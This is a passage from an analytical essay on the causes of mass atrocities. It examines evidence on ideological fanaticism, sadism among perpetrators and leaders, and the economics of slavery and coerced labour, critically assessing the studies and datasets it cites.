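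The prediction test is more troubling. Still, a real but modest effect can easily add little to a prediction, especially when reception varies mostly between communes and the model already accounts for those differences. Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant link between reception and killing across whole communes, but that comparison cannot use the differences in reception that hills create between nearby places. The broadcasts probably increased participation, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than it looks.

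Straus thought radio had some effect, mainly on the more committed killers, but could not explain most of the participation. The most extreme broadcasts came after the bulk of the killing. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate could not disprove Straus's main argument that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence.

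The 10% is also the effect of only one station, which is much narrower than the effect of ideology. Villages with and without reception had the same extremist government and many of the same local officials, so comparing them cannot detect the influence of beliefs they shared. The comparison also does not show how the station influenced listeners. They may have come to hate Tutsis, or they may have learned that they could loot safely and that refusing to take part was risky.

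### Counting deaths by motive

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* tries to measure how often ideology matters, using its dataset of 116 events since 1800. The ten worst events account for 68% of the deaths, and the essay considers fanaticism a major driver of eight of them. Those eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the mass killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which the list splits into three entries. The essay attributes the other two mainly to different causes: the First World War to competition between great powers, and King Leopold's rule of the Congo to greed.

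The essay also divides deaths by motive and by type of regime. This analysis covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the dataset's 266 million:

| Who was responsible | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
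| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

The rows overlap because they divide the same deaths both by motive and by regime. Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths that the essay attributes to fanatics. Part of this overlap comes from the definitions, because the essay defines totalitarianism partly by complete ideological control.

The researchers did the coding themselves, and they say they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. They linked one of the ten worst events to fanaticism if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism and they judged fanaticism to be among its handful of most important causes. They think fanaticism was plausibly the single most important cause of only some of these events, such as the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution. The 69% is therefore best read as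 the share of deaths in which fanaticism played a large part, not the share that would have been avoided without it. Such figures can differ widely in the case of Rwanda, where a count of this kind could put the whole genocide under fanaticism, while Yanagizawa-Drott estimated one radio station's contribution at 10%.

The dataset also covers mass violence in general, so it includes soldiers who died in the First World War. Leader Maynard counts only campaigns that target civilians, generally with a threshold of 10,000 deaths a year, and Valentino requires 50,000 civilian deaths within five years. Leaving out soldiers killed in wars between great powers might well raise the share of deaths linked to fanaticism.

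### Circularity and the Indonesian killings

The essay defines fanaticism partly as a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Since people who commit atrocities are violent, the link it finds between fanaticism and atrocities may be true by definition. The essay's best answer is that several of the worst perpetrators held these views long before they had power. Hitler set out his racial theories and advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before taking office, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906.

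This helps with the question of which came first, but we remember these men because of what they did later. A proper test would also count fanatics who never killed anyone, and there seem to be a lot of them. The essay's own very rough estimate is that 500 million to 1 billion people alive today could count as ideological fanatics.

Comparisons that include countries without mass killings are therefore more informative. Yanagizawa-Drott cites one by Barbara Harff, who found that conflicts were significantly more likely to turn into political mass killing when persecuting certain groups was the official ideology of the ruling elite. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, analysed data from 1800 to 2020 and found that all three were associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. His model starts with a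 desire for territory and adds hostility between groups, so ideology doesn't replace material motives. Such associations could also arise because wars and crises produce both extreme beliefs and killing.

Conquest itself may produce extreme beliefs. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a description of the Mongols, whose ambitions were at first limited to Mongolia. In this account, Genghis Khan and his followers came to believe that he had divine grace only as their victories mounted. They also came to treat anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy.

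Readers of the essay raised a related objection, citing Indonesia, where the army and its civilian allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge in 1965–66. The United States encouraged and supported the killers, and Leader Maynard says it "heavily facilitated" the killing, partly for ideological reasons. These readers took the case as evidence that people who see themselves as rational defenders of freedom can also help commit an atrocity.

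The essay's defenders accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism and the failure of liberal states to live up to their own principles. Another reader noted that Marxists often say the same about communist atrocities. The reply was that the two systems differ in design. American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public because those actions were incompatible with the rules of their system, whereas concentrating power in one party and suppressing class enemies are central to Marxism-Leninism.

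That is a good argument for courts, elections and a free press, but it does not solve the problem with the coding. Anti-communism is not one of the three ideologies on the essay's list. If an ideology counts as fanatical once its followers have taken part in a massacre, no case could count against the theory. To avoid this, a coder would have to show from what the officials said and wrote beforehand that they had the same certainty and hatred as other fanatics. Leader Maynard's approach handles such cases better because he expects to find the dangerous ideas in the ordinary security politics of any state. One of his four main examples is the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War.

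In the totals, Indonesia hardly matters. Blaming democracies for a full million additional deaths would raise their share by about 0.4 percentage points.

### What the dataset leaves out

Excluding most famines has a much larger effect. Adding the famine deaths in British India and counting Britain as a democracy could raise the democratic share from under 3% to as much as 13%. Others would classify Britain differently, because Indians could not vote its government out. The essay also leaves out the Atlantic and Arab or Islamic slave trades, because most of those deaths happened before 1800.

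Adding 15 million deaths for each of the two slave trades (the essay's minimum), 30 million for British India and 30 million for Mao's Great Leap Forward would raise the total from 253 million to 343 million. Fanatical actors would then account for about 51% of deaths, or 59% if Mao's famine is attributed to fanaticism. This check is rough, because a fair count would also have to include other atrocities from before 1800. But it suggests that the essay's main finding, that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence since 1800, depends a good deal on leaving out deaths caused by neglect and the pursuit of profit.

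Adjusting for world population makes less difference. The Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten, and the number of entries linked to fanaticism would fall from eight to seven.

A more basic limitation is that the few cases that dominate the count are not independent. The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together account for well over 100 million deaths, but Stalin and Mao both built on Marxism, and Stalin's Soviet Union fought in the war. The essay also describes Hitler, Stalin and Mao as highly malevolent, and the line between a leader's personality and ideology as blurry. It is therefore hard to say whether as many people would have died under less malevolent leaders with the same beliefs.

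## How much cruelty comes from people who enjoy it?

A leader who likes hurting people has a reason to continue after the enemy is beaten and the ideology has lost its appeal. The same is true of a guard or a soldier. But people use the word "sadism" for at least four different things:

- enjoying the pain of any victim
- enjoying the pain of an enemy or a wrongdoer
- finding fighting exciting
- acting cruelly to impress others, such as comrades or officers

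One way to distinguish the pleasures people take in violence is to ask what would spoil each one. Someone who enjoys any victim's pain would lose interest if the victim felt nothing. Someone who enjoys an enemy's pain would also lose interest if the victim turned out to be a harmless stranger. A fighter who loves combat would get bored if his opponent didn't resist, and a man showing off would stop if nobody was watching.

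Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, counts only the first two as sadism, because only they involve wanting someone to suffer. This includes people who want a wrongdoer to suffer but take no pleasure in it. Standard questionnaires are less precise. Respondents to one say whether watching a fist fight excites them, and respondents to another say whether they have humiliated others "to keep them in line". Someone could say yes to the first because they find fights exciting, and to the second because they want control, without wanting anyone to suffer.

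### Killing bugs and blasting noise

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for people who enjoy hurting innocent victims. They ran two experiments, each with usable data from 71 psychology students.

In the first, students had to choose between killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs had names, including Muffin and Tootsie, and the killing machine was a coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About 27% of students chose to kill and another 27% to help. The experimenters had deliberately left out any pleasant option, so these figures don't show that half the students liked killing.

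Students who scored higher on a questionnaire with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose to kill the bugs. Each increase of one standard deviation in their scores roughly doubled the odds. Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not. Low scorers showed no such difference. But the link between scores and choices lost statistical significance when the researchers stopped adjusting for gender and fear of bugs.

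The second experiment comes closer to testing for a terminal preference, because some students had to do extra work to hurt someone. They played a computer game against an opponent, who did not exist, and the winner could blast the loser with up to five seconds of loud noise. The opponent never chose to blast them. In one group of 32, students could blast the opponent immediately after winning. In another group of 39, they first had to count letters in a page of nonsense text.

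Students who scored high on sadism or on psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) used stronger blasts when blasting took no work. When it did take work, only sadism predicted which students would do the work. After adjustment for other traits, however, sadism's link to doing the work fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

So a few people may put up with a few minutes of boredom to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them, though only with a noise. The high scorers scored high only compared with their classmates, so the experiments don't show how common sadists are, let alone how many would torture someone.

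### What former combatants say

Psychologists who work with former fighters study appetitive aggression, which is violence that the perpetrator finds exciting or rewarding in itself, as opposed to violence in self-defence or for some gain. The concept comes from *Fascination violence* (Elbert, Weierstall and Schauer, 2010).

Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 former members of armed groups at a United Nations demobilisation camp in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. They put a full set of questions about enjoying violence to the 95 who arrived in early 2013, when fighting in the region was intense:

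| What they said | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Defeating a strong opponent was more pleasurable than defeating a weak one | 74% |
| It was exciting to make an opponent really suffer | 48% |
| Seeing the victims' blood made fighting more enjoyable | 29% |
| They enjoyed hearing others tell how they had killed | 23% |
| They had harmed others just because they wanted to | 9% |
| Attacking people was sexually arousing | 5% |

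The first answer is mostly about the thrill of a contest, since a sadist might well prefer a weak victim. The second is about an enemy's pain. The people who harmed others just because they wanted to came closest to enjoying pain regardless of whose it was, but they were a small minority, even in a group where 93% had killed someone.

These percentages may not hold for former fighters in general. The 118 people who had come through the camp in 2012 answered a different questionnaire, which covered only the previous four weeks, and their appetitive aggression scores averaged about 3 out of 60. The later group averaged 22 out of 60, but on a different scale, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Still, a soldier's answer probably depends a lot on how recently he fought and how researchers ask. Köbach and colleagues point out that the people most attracted to violence may avoid official demobilisation.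 If so, the sample understates how common the attraction is.

Women also report enjoying violence. *Appetitive Aggression in Women*, a comparison of male and female combatants, concludes that this enjoyment probably has more to do with how much violence people have committed than with their sex.

Scientific American's *Psychology of War Helps to Explain Atrocities* describes transcripts, published in 2011, of German prisoners whom the Allies secretly recorded during the Second World War. Some of the prisoners were fascinated by violence and by hunting people down. The recordings offer a check on interviews because the prisoners didn't know anyone was listening, so they were not trying to please a researcher or mislead a court. But they were talking to other soldiers, and some of what sounds like pleasure may have been boasting.

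### How to train a torturer

Torture is a better place to look for sadists than combat, because the victim is helpless and the torturer is usually in no danger. *The Education of a Torturer* (Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros, 1986) examines conscripts who tortured prisoners for the Greek military police under the dictatorship of 1967–74. It draws on the testimony of 21 former soldiers at trials in 1975 and on Haritos-Fatouros's later interviews with 16 of them.

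The military police selected recruits for their strength and for coming from anti-communist families. Officers then cursed, kicked and flogged them, made them run until they collapsed, and told them how lucky they were to have joined such a powerful force. Lectures taught them to hate communists, and instructors called the prisoners "worms". One officer warned that any warder who helped a prisoner would take that prisoner's place.

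Recruits moved towards torture in small steps. They began by carrying food to the cells. Then they stood guard while older soldiers tortured people and occasionally ordered the recruits to give a prisoner "some blows". After that they had to join in group beatings, and later to use other methods. Finally, the commander appointed them prison warders or chief torturers without warning, so they had no time to think about it. Those who forced a confession often got leave, and torturers could expect help finding a job after their service. Some may have cooperated for the sake of their careers, as in the Argentine secret police.

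Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros found no record of sadistic or disturbed behaviour before the men joined the army. They concluded that torturers have normal personalities, and Haritos-Fatouros later wrote a book arguing that the torturer is "not born, but made". There is good evidence that training helped make these men torturers, because it was elaborate and the soldiers described it in detail. The evidence that they had no prior disposition to torture is weaker, because men who had been on trial for torture had strong reason to emphasise what their officers did to them, and nobody compared them with the conscripts the officers passed over. One of the torturers, Michaelis Petrou, said that a recruit had to "show aggression" to be chosen, so officers may have picked men who took to violence more easily than others, or men who were good at feigning aggression.

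*Violence Workers* (Huggins, Haritos-Fatouros and Zimbardo, 2002), a study of Brazilian police during and around the military regime of 1964–85, came to similar conclusions. It drew on long interviews with 23 policemen, 14 of whom had tortured or murdered people themselves. The researchers knew about these 14 from human rights groups' lists or from associates, according to the Perpetrator Studies Network's (2023) summary of a related article, *Legacies of Authoritarianism*. *Moral universes of Brazilian torturers*, a lecture by Huggins, lists six conditions that went with state torture in Brazil, none of them about the torturer's personality. They include unchecked executive rule, secrecy and a division of labour that let each man deny responsibility.

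Most other studies support this. Collard (2023) reviews this literature in *'Nothing is Lost, Everything is . . . Transferred'* and reports that personality and background alone don't seem to distinguish people who will torture from those who won't. Training usually desensitizes recruits first to their own pain, then to the pain they inflict.

But torturers who were ordinary when they started may still have enjoyed the work, and interviews are a poor way to find out. According to Brazzil, a magazine that covered Huggins's research, Brazilian policemen despised torturers even more than murderers, so each man tended to say that his colleagues were torturers and he was not. A man who denies being a torturer is unlikely to admit that he enjoyed torture.

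An organisation may also have practical reasons to keep sadists out. Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros doubt that anyone could train a "deranged sadist" to torture effectively, because a torturer has to control himself. At S-21, a guard who lost control could kill a prisoner before the confession was complete. This argument applies only to organisations that need something from the victim. If the organisation only wants to punish or terrorise people, a sadist's lack of restraint may not matter much to the people in charge.

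### Did the enjoyment come first?

Among the Congolese fighters, the best predictor of enjoying violence was how many kinds of violent acts a person had committed. How many kinds of trauma they had suffered or witnessed mattered far less. Those who had mutilated someone scored highest on enjoyment. Köbach and colleagues questioned each person only once, so the link could mean that committing violence leads people to enjoy it, or that people who enjoy it commit more.

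Much of the enjoyment seems to have come later. About two-thirds of the 213 fighters said that an armed group had recruited them by force at least once, and a similar share had first joined as children, so a love of violence can't be the main reason most of them became fighters. In *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* (Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, 2013), former fighters also say that violence frightened them at first but came to seem normal with repetition. The lieutenant in Battalion 101 who learned to enjoy killing went through a similar change.

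In *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, Baumeister and Campbell (1999) suggest that people can come to enjoy cruelty through an opponent process. Hurting someone is upsetting at first, and the body counteracts the distress with a pleasant reaction, much as relief follows a parachute jump. With repetition the distress fades and the pleasant reaction grows, until some people seek it out. If this is right, an institution can turn people who had no wish to hurt anyone into sadists. Earlier differences between people could still matter, because even after the same training and number of killings, some people would probably enjoy killing more than others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assess recruits before they had hurt anyone and follow them through the war, which none of these studies did.

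In *Evil* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister argues that only a small minority of perpetrators are sadists and that most come to do terrible things gradually. He calls the opposite belief the myth of pure evil. One part of that myth, as Webster and Saucier (2013) summarise it, is that evil people hurt others merely for pleasure. Baumeister draws on case studies, newspaper stories, reviews of other research and his own experiments. This evidence is broad, but it doesn't come from a representative sample of perpetrators, so it can't reliably show what percentage are sadists. Perpetrators also tend to hide their pleasure, and victims may mistake a torturer's pretence or nervous laughter for pleasure.

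Nearly half of the Congolese fighters interviewed said they found an opponent's suffering exciting. Whether this contradicts Baumeister depends on what "sadist" means. People who would hurt anybody for pleasure may well be rare, even if people who enjoy an enemy's pain after years of war can be common in at least some armed groups.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are more worried about leaders. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared several of the four "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again". Stalin turned on former friends,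 gave detailed instructions for torturing victims and made their relatives watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture, according to the one biography Althaus and Baumann cite on this point.

Some of these stories are better evidence of sadism than others. Stalin's instructions could have served to extract confessions or spread fear. The victims in the film Hitler enjoyed had tried to murder him, so his pleasure may have come from revenge. Only the claim about Mao describes pleasure in torture more generally. Psychopathy doesn't imply sadism either, because a psychopath may not care about other people's pain. A ruler with that indifference would be a reason to worry about incidental s-risks as well as agential ones.

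Knowing what dead leaders did also makes it hard to diagnose them impartially. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in those who did more good. They compare the three dictators with autocrats who seemed kinder and whose policies were relatively beneficial, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. But if we judge these men's characters partly by their policies, the comparison has the same problem.

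One solution is to hide the names. Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros describe a 1976 study in which Molly Harrower gave 15 experts the ink-blot test reports of eight Nazi war criminals, including Hermann Göring, mixed with those of eight Americans. The experts couldn't tell which were which, and they judged equal numbers of each group to be well adjusted. The result is a warning against judging with hindsight, though a person can be well adjusted in most respects and still enjoy cruelty. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those with enough self-control to hide their traits. That would explain a normal test result, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove.

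Even so, a rare motive could do a lot of damage if a ruler has it. Suppose that one person in a hundred enjoys any victim's pain. A prison service of 1,000 would have about ten such people, each able to hurt only the prisoners within reach. If the head of state is such a person, all 1,000 staff may be carrying out a sadist's orders, and most of them need not enjoy it, as the policemen at Józefów showed. The chance of getting such a ruler may be higher than one in a hundred, because narcissistic and manipulative people are often obsessed with gaining power.

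The stories about the dictators do not show that their pleasure caused most of the deaths. Hitler's film was about a handful of plotters, and the famine of the Great Leap Forward can be explained without supposing that Mao enjoyed it. A ruler's sadism may therefore affect how much certain victims suffer more than how many people die. That is still a serious concern for s-risks, particularly if advanced technology lets such a ruler inflict suffering on an unprecedented scale, as Althaus and Baumann fear.

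## How did slavery for profit produce so much suffering?

The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries under many rulers, so no single cruel leader can explain it. Thousands of merchants, captains and planters took part, mostly for money. DiGiovanni's guide uses slavery as the precedent for incidental s-risks, but this precedent is apt only if profit explains most of what the slaveholders did.

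### From capture to landing

About 12.5 million people left Africa on slave ships between 1501 and 1866, according to estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database that historians built from voyage records. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried 5.8 million of them and British ships 3.3 million. SlaveVoyages estimates that about 10.7 million landed, mainly in the Americas. Nearly all of the other 1.8 million or so, roughly one in seven of those who left, died on the way.

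These figures exclude everyone who died in Africa during capture, on the march to the coast or while waiting for a ship. If the whole trade killed more than 15 million people, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates, most of the deaths must have happened on land, where the records are much worse.

Many captives also spent months on board before the ship sailed, because captains bought people a few at a time. In 1677, the *Sarah Bonadventure* took five months and 22 purchases to collect 100 people, according to Smallwood's *The Political Economy of the Slave Ship*. Historians usually measure mortality from the day a ship left the coast. *Slave Purchasing Strategies and Shipboard Mortality* (2023) argues for measuring it from the day each captive boarded, since a considerable number died before the crossing began.

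Klein, Engerman and colleagues (2001), in *Transoceanic Mortality*, give averages for the crossing itself. The last column here divides their average number of deaths by the average number of captives:

| Years | Voyages | Days at sea | Monthly deaths per 1,000 captives | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1676–1700 | 105 | 73 | 98 | 23% |
| 1726–1750 | 197 | 84 | 57 | 14% |
| 1776–1800 | 650 | 61 | 46 | 8% |
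| 1826–1850 | 491 | 40 | 60 | 8% |
| 1851–1864 | 20 | 47 | 197 | 26% |

Shorter voyages saved lives. Between 1776–1800 and 1826–1850, the monthly death rate on slave ships rose by about a third, but the crossing became about a third shorter, so the share of captives who died hardly changed.

Death rates also depended on where the captives departed from. In 1701–25, captives from the Bight of Biafra died at nearly three times the monthly rate of those from the neighbouring Bight of Benin, according to Klein and colleagues, although their sample includes only 17 Biafran voyages. Eltis (1984), in *Mortality and Voyage Length in the Middle Passage*, found that all the nineteenth-century ships in his sample from the deadliest regions had high death rates. Chance epidemics would have struck only some of these ships, so many of the captives may already have been ill or starving when they boarded.

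### Crowding and the price of captives

Captains crowded their ships because each additional captive was another person to sell. *Determinants of Slave and Crew Mortality in the Atlantic Slave Trade* finds that captives in the late 1700s died mainly of gastrointestinal diseases, and that congestion and poor food probably helped dysentery spread. Yet for years historians couldn't find a link between crowding and deaths. One explanation was that captains all loaded people up to the point where further deaths would cancel the gain, which would leave disease and bad weather to account for the differences in death rates between ships.

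Solar and Duquette (2017) found in *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality* that the database listed the wrong sizes for many ships. After they corrected the tonnages, each additional captive per ton was associated with a death rate about 3.2 percentage points higher on British ships. They found no statistically significant link on ships from France or other countries.

Even an effect of this size gave captains little reason to leave people behind. Suppose that a 200-ton ship loses 10% of its captives when it carries 300. By this estimate, loading 400 would raise the death rate to 11.6%. Deaths would rise from 30 to 46, but the captain would land about 354 people instead of 270. Leaving aside food and other costs, loading the extra 100 would be profitable if a captive cost less than 84% as much in Africa as in America. Crowding was therefore profitable when captives were cheap to buy, though each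 death lost more money as their price rose. Captains probably calculated less exactly than this, since more than 60% of them made only one slaving voyage.

In 1788 Parliament passed Dolben's Act, which limited how many captives a British ship could carry for its tonnage. It also required a surgeon on board and created bonuses for captains and surgeons, as the economist Richard Jensen recounts. *Visualizing the Middle Passage* calculates from Liverpool shipping registers that the median deck space per captive was 6.3 square feet before the Act, 7.3 in 1789–99, and 9.4 after Parliament tightened the rules again. Abolitionists' famous diagram of the slave ship *Brooks* shows 470 people lying side by side, which is roughly what the new law allowed. On its four earlier voyages, the *Brooks* had carried between 609 and 740.

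Solar and Duquette find a clear link between crowding and deaths on British ships before the Act, but their estimates for later voyages are too imprecise to rule one out. They also find that copper sheathing, which let ships cross faster, was associated with a death rate about 3 percentage points lower. Captains used part of this improvement to carry more people, packing coppered ships about 10% more tightly.

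### When force costs less than wages

A planter who had bought a worker still had to make that person work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model this with an employer who cares only about profit and a worker who owns nothing. The employer can spend money on "guns", their term for anything that makes leaving worse for the worker, such as guards, courts that favor the employer, or confiscated identity papers. The employer also announces what the worker will receive if a job succeeds and how severe the punishment will be if it fails.

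The worker then decides whether to stay. Running away yields the outside option, *ū*, minus the harm that the guns do, *g*. A worker who stays chooses an effort level, *a*, which is also the probability of success, and bears its cost, *c(a)*. The employer wants the cheapest combination of pay and punishment that keeps the worker from leaving and makes the chosen effort worthwhile. It consists of:

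- pay after success: (1 − *a*)*c′(a)* + *c(a)* + *ū* − *g*
- punishment after failure: *a c′(a)* − *c(a)* − *ū* + *g*

Here *c′(a)* is the burden that slightly more effort puts on the worker. Each unit of force, *g*, cuts the pay for success by one unit. The job succeeds with probability *a*, so each unit of force saves the employer *a* on average. The employer therefore gains by buying more force as long as another unit costs less than *a*.

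For example, suppose the outside option is worth 5, and spending 10 on guards makes running away worse by 15. For the worker's effort, take *c(a)* = −20[*a* + ln(1 − *a*)], so that a 50% chance of success costs about 4 and an 80% chance about 16. Rounded, the results are:

| Chance of success | Guards | Pay after success | Punishment after failure | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
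| 80% | no | 37 | 43 | 30 |
| 80% | yes | 22 | 58 | 28 |
| 50% | no | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | yes | 4 | 16 | 12 |

The same guards save money when the employer wants hard work but cost more than they save when the employer wants less. They also leave the worker 15 units worse off to make the employer 2 units better off. The model's most important implication for suffering for profit is probably that an employer who gives the worker's pain no weight will accept any amount of it for a small saving.

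In the model, workers with nowhere to go fare worst. Employers use less force on people with good alternatives, even though they are more tempted to leave. Each success from these workers costs more, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves less money. The model also implies that a market in slaves makes enslaved people worse off, because sales move them to more productive owners, who gain more from force.

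### The price of a replacement

In the basic model, the employer loses nothing by punishing a worker. But a real slaveholder who injured or killed a worker lost someone he had paid for, so his restraint depended partly on the price of a replacement.

Suppose a worker earns the planter 10 a year and lives for 20 years at a bearable pace, but earns 15 a year and lives for eight years at a killing pace. If a new worker costs 40, the planter makes 8 a year at the bearable pace (10 − 40/20) and 10 at the killing pace (15 − 40/8). If a new worker costs 100, the planter makes 5 a year at the bearable pace and 2.5 at the killing pace. The bearable pace becomes more profitable once the price of a new worker rises above about 67. An employer who pays nothing for new workers, as was the case in many labour camps, has no such financial reason to keep them alive.

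For much of the history of Caribbean sugar slavery, planters could replace enslaved workers fairly cheaply. The workers dug holes for the cane by hand, and at harvest the mills ran through the night. Many planters expected them to grow much of their own food in the little time left. On most sugar islands, deaths exceeded births for most of the slave era, and planters made up the difference with new captives from Africa.

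In the United States, Congress banned the import of slaves starting in 1808, so planters had to buy from one another. Yet the enslaved population of the South grew about 2.6% a year, almost entirely from births, from 1.1 million in 1810 to 3.95 million in 1860, according to the census figures in *Slavery in the United States*. Slave prices had begun to climb well before the ban. Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss (1999) found that they more than doubled in South Carolina between the 1760s and the early nineteenth century, largely because of the price of rice.

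The comparison can't isolate the effect of price, because growing sugar was unusually hard work and the Caribbean had deadlier diseases. Better evidence would be planters in one place changing their behaviour as prices changed. Global Black History, a popular website, reports that planters in the Americas began offering women incentives to have children around the 1770s, as captives became more expensive. Khan (2022) discusses a calculation by the historian Philip Curtin that in Africa it cost significantly more to raise a child to 14 than to buy an adult captive. Khan thinks Curtin overestimated the cost of food, because his prices included hauling it to European ships and loading it.

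The high price of enslaved people protected their bodies more than the rest of their lives. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the material conditions of American slaves compared favourably with those of free industrial workers, but he excluded psychological conditions from this claim (Pseudoerasmus, 2014, *Plant breeding, not working slaves harder, drove cotton productivity gains*). A child's high price encouraged an owner to feed the child, but it also gave him a reason to sell the child away from its parents.

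### Whipping on the Barrow plantation

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that historians had exaggerated whipping and neglected rewards. As the New York Review of Books summarised their case, owners offered prizes, holidays, bonuses and promotions because they could not beat the right attitude into people. Whipping survived in the South, on this account, because the alternatives, hunger and prison, cost a slaveowner more than they cost a northern employer. A slaveowner who locked up a worker lost labour he had already paid for.

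Fogel and Engerman's figures on whipping came from the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter. Over 23 months in 1840–41, Barrow recorded 160 whippings that he gave or ordered. To find the average per field hand, they used the number of workers in an 1854 inventory of his estate, according to a page from San José State University. If the plantation had grown by then, their average was too low. Macmillan's *How Often Were Slaves Whipped?* counts 77 field workers, which works out to about 1.1 whippings per worker per year.

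The historian Herbert Gutman thought other statistics were more relevant than an average. The same diary shows a whipping every four and a half days, and 60 of the 77 field workers were whipped at least once. Even the workers who weren't whipped would have known about a beating nearly every week.

We learn more about coercion from Gutman's approach, because a threat can control people even if an owner rarely carries it out. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model, an employer who could observe effort perfectly would never need to punish anyone, but the workers would still work out of fear. A low number of whippings is therefore poor evidence of mild treatment.

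### Did torture make cotton cheaper?

The historian Edward Baptist makes a much stronger claim about violence. He says that enslavers measured output "to calibrate torture" and so forced pickers to find faster ways to work, in a passage reproduced in Civil War Memory's *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014). He wants to explain a rise in labour productivity on cotton plantations between 1800 and 1860, which he puts at 400%, according to *Baptism by Blood Cotton* (Pseudoerasmus, 2014), a critical blog post.

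The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute much of the increase to better seed. Planters adopted a succession of new cotton varieties that were easier to pick because they had larger bolls and sometimes grew taller. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (The Junto, 2015), Baptist accepted that seed was probably part of the reason, but said that according to survivors of slavery, torture was the "ultimate cause". In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode accused Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence.

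Constant violence could not by itself explain rising output. A reader made this objection in the comments on The Junto's *Continuing the Debate on Slavery and Capitalism* (2015), saying that Baptist gave no good evidence that slaveholders' methods or the intensity of their violence had changed. Baptist answered that survivors' narratives show owners adopting a new system around 1800. The survivors' testimony is strong evidence that owners used torture to make people pick faster, but much weaker evidence about what caused a 60-year trend that few people could have observed from beginning to end. Seed better explains the growth in output.

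Force could still have kept cotton output high in every year, even if better seed caused the increase from one year to the next. Better seed could also have made plantations more violent. In the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model, employers have more reason to use force when their workers can produce more, because each bit of extra effort is worth more. Technology that replaces workers reduces this kind of cruelty, but technology that only makes them more productive can increase it.

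### What profit leaves unexplained

Some of the suffering increased profits but wasn't necessary to make one. British traders stayed in business until Parliament abolished their trade in 1807, even though each captive by then had about 50% more space than before Dolben's Act. Before the act, competing merchants had little reason to give up even a small part of their income to spare captives the worst crowding.

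Fear of revolt explains other cruelties. *Visualizing the Middle Passage* describes the French ship *Marie-Séraphique*, on which 41 crew guarded 307 captives in 1769–70. The crew left the women unchained but shackled the men in pairs at night and locked them to long chains on deck by day, while almost all the sailors stayed behind a high wooden barricade. None of this made the captives more valuable, and chaining sick men together is unlikely to have helped them survive. But the crew couldn't have held so many people without force, and treating them worse gave the crew more reason to fear revolt.

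On land, owners also used violence that is hard to connect with either output or security. Porter's *Profits Versus Paternalism?* (2016) quotes Baptist's list of objects that owners turned into instruments of torture, including carpenters' tools, pokers and smoothing irons. Using whatever was within reach suggests rage more than a calculated use of incentives. Sexual violence did not increase the harvest either, although any resulting children became the owner's property. Fogel and Engerman thought brutal and sadistic masters were relatively rare, but The New York Review of Books found the basis for their whipping figures slender. Even if such masters were rare, the law gave the people they owned almost no protection, and an owner who enjoyed domination could pay for it out of his profits.

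Racism helps to explain whom Europeans enslaved. Smallwood draws on the historian David Eltis's argument that economics alone would have favoured enslaving other Europeans. If Eltis is right, merchants passed up a cheaper source of labour because they would not treat fellow Europeans as property. Racism also made coercion easier in the Americas, where a Black person who ran away could rarely pass as free and so had poor prospects even beyond the plantation.

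## Did forced-labour camps serve production or punishment?

Slaveholders had some reason to keep their workers alive, because replacements cost money. Governments that arrest people or conscript villagers do not have to buy them, and they may also imprison people for reasons unrelated to work.

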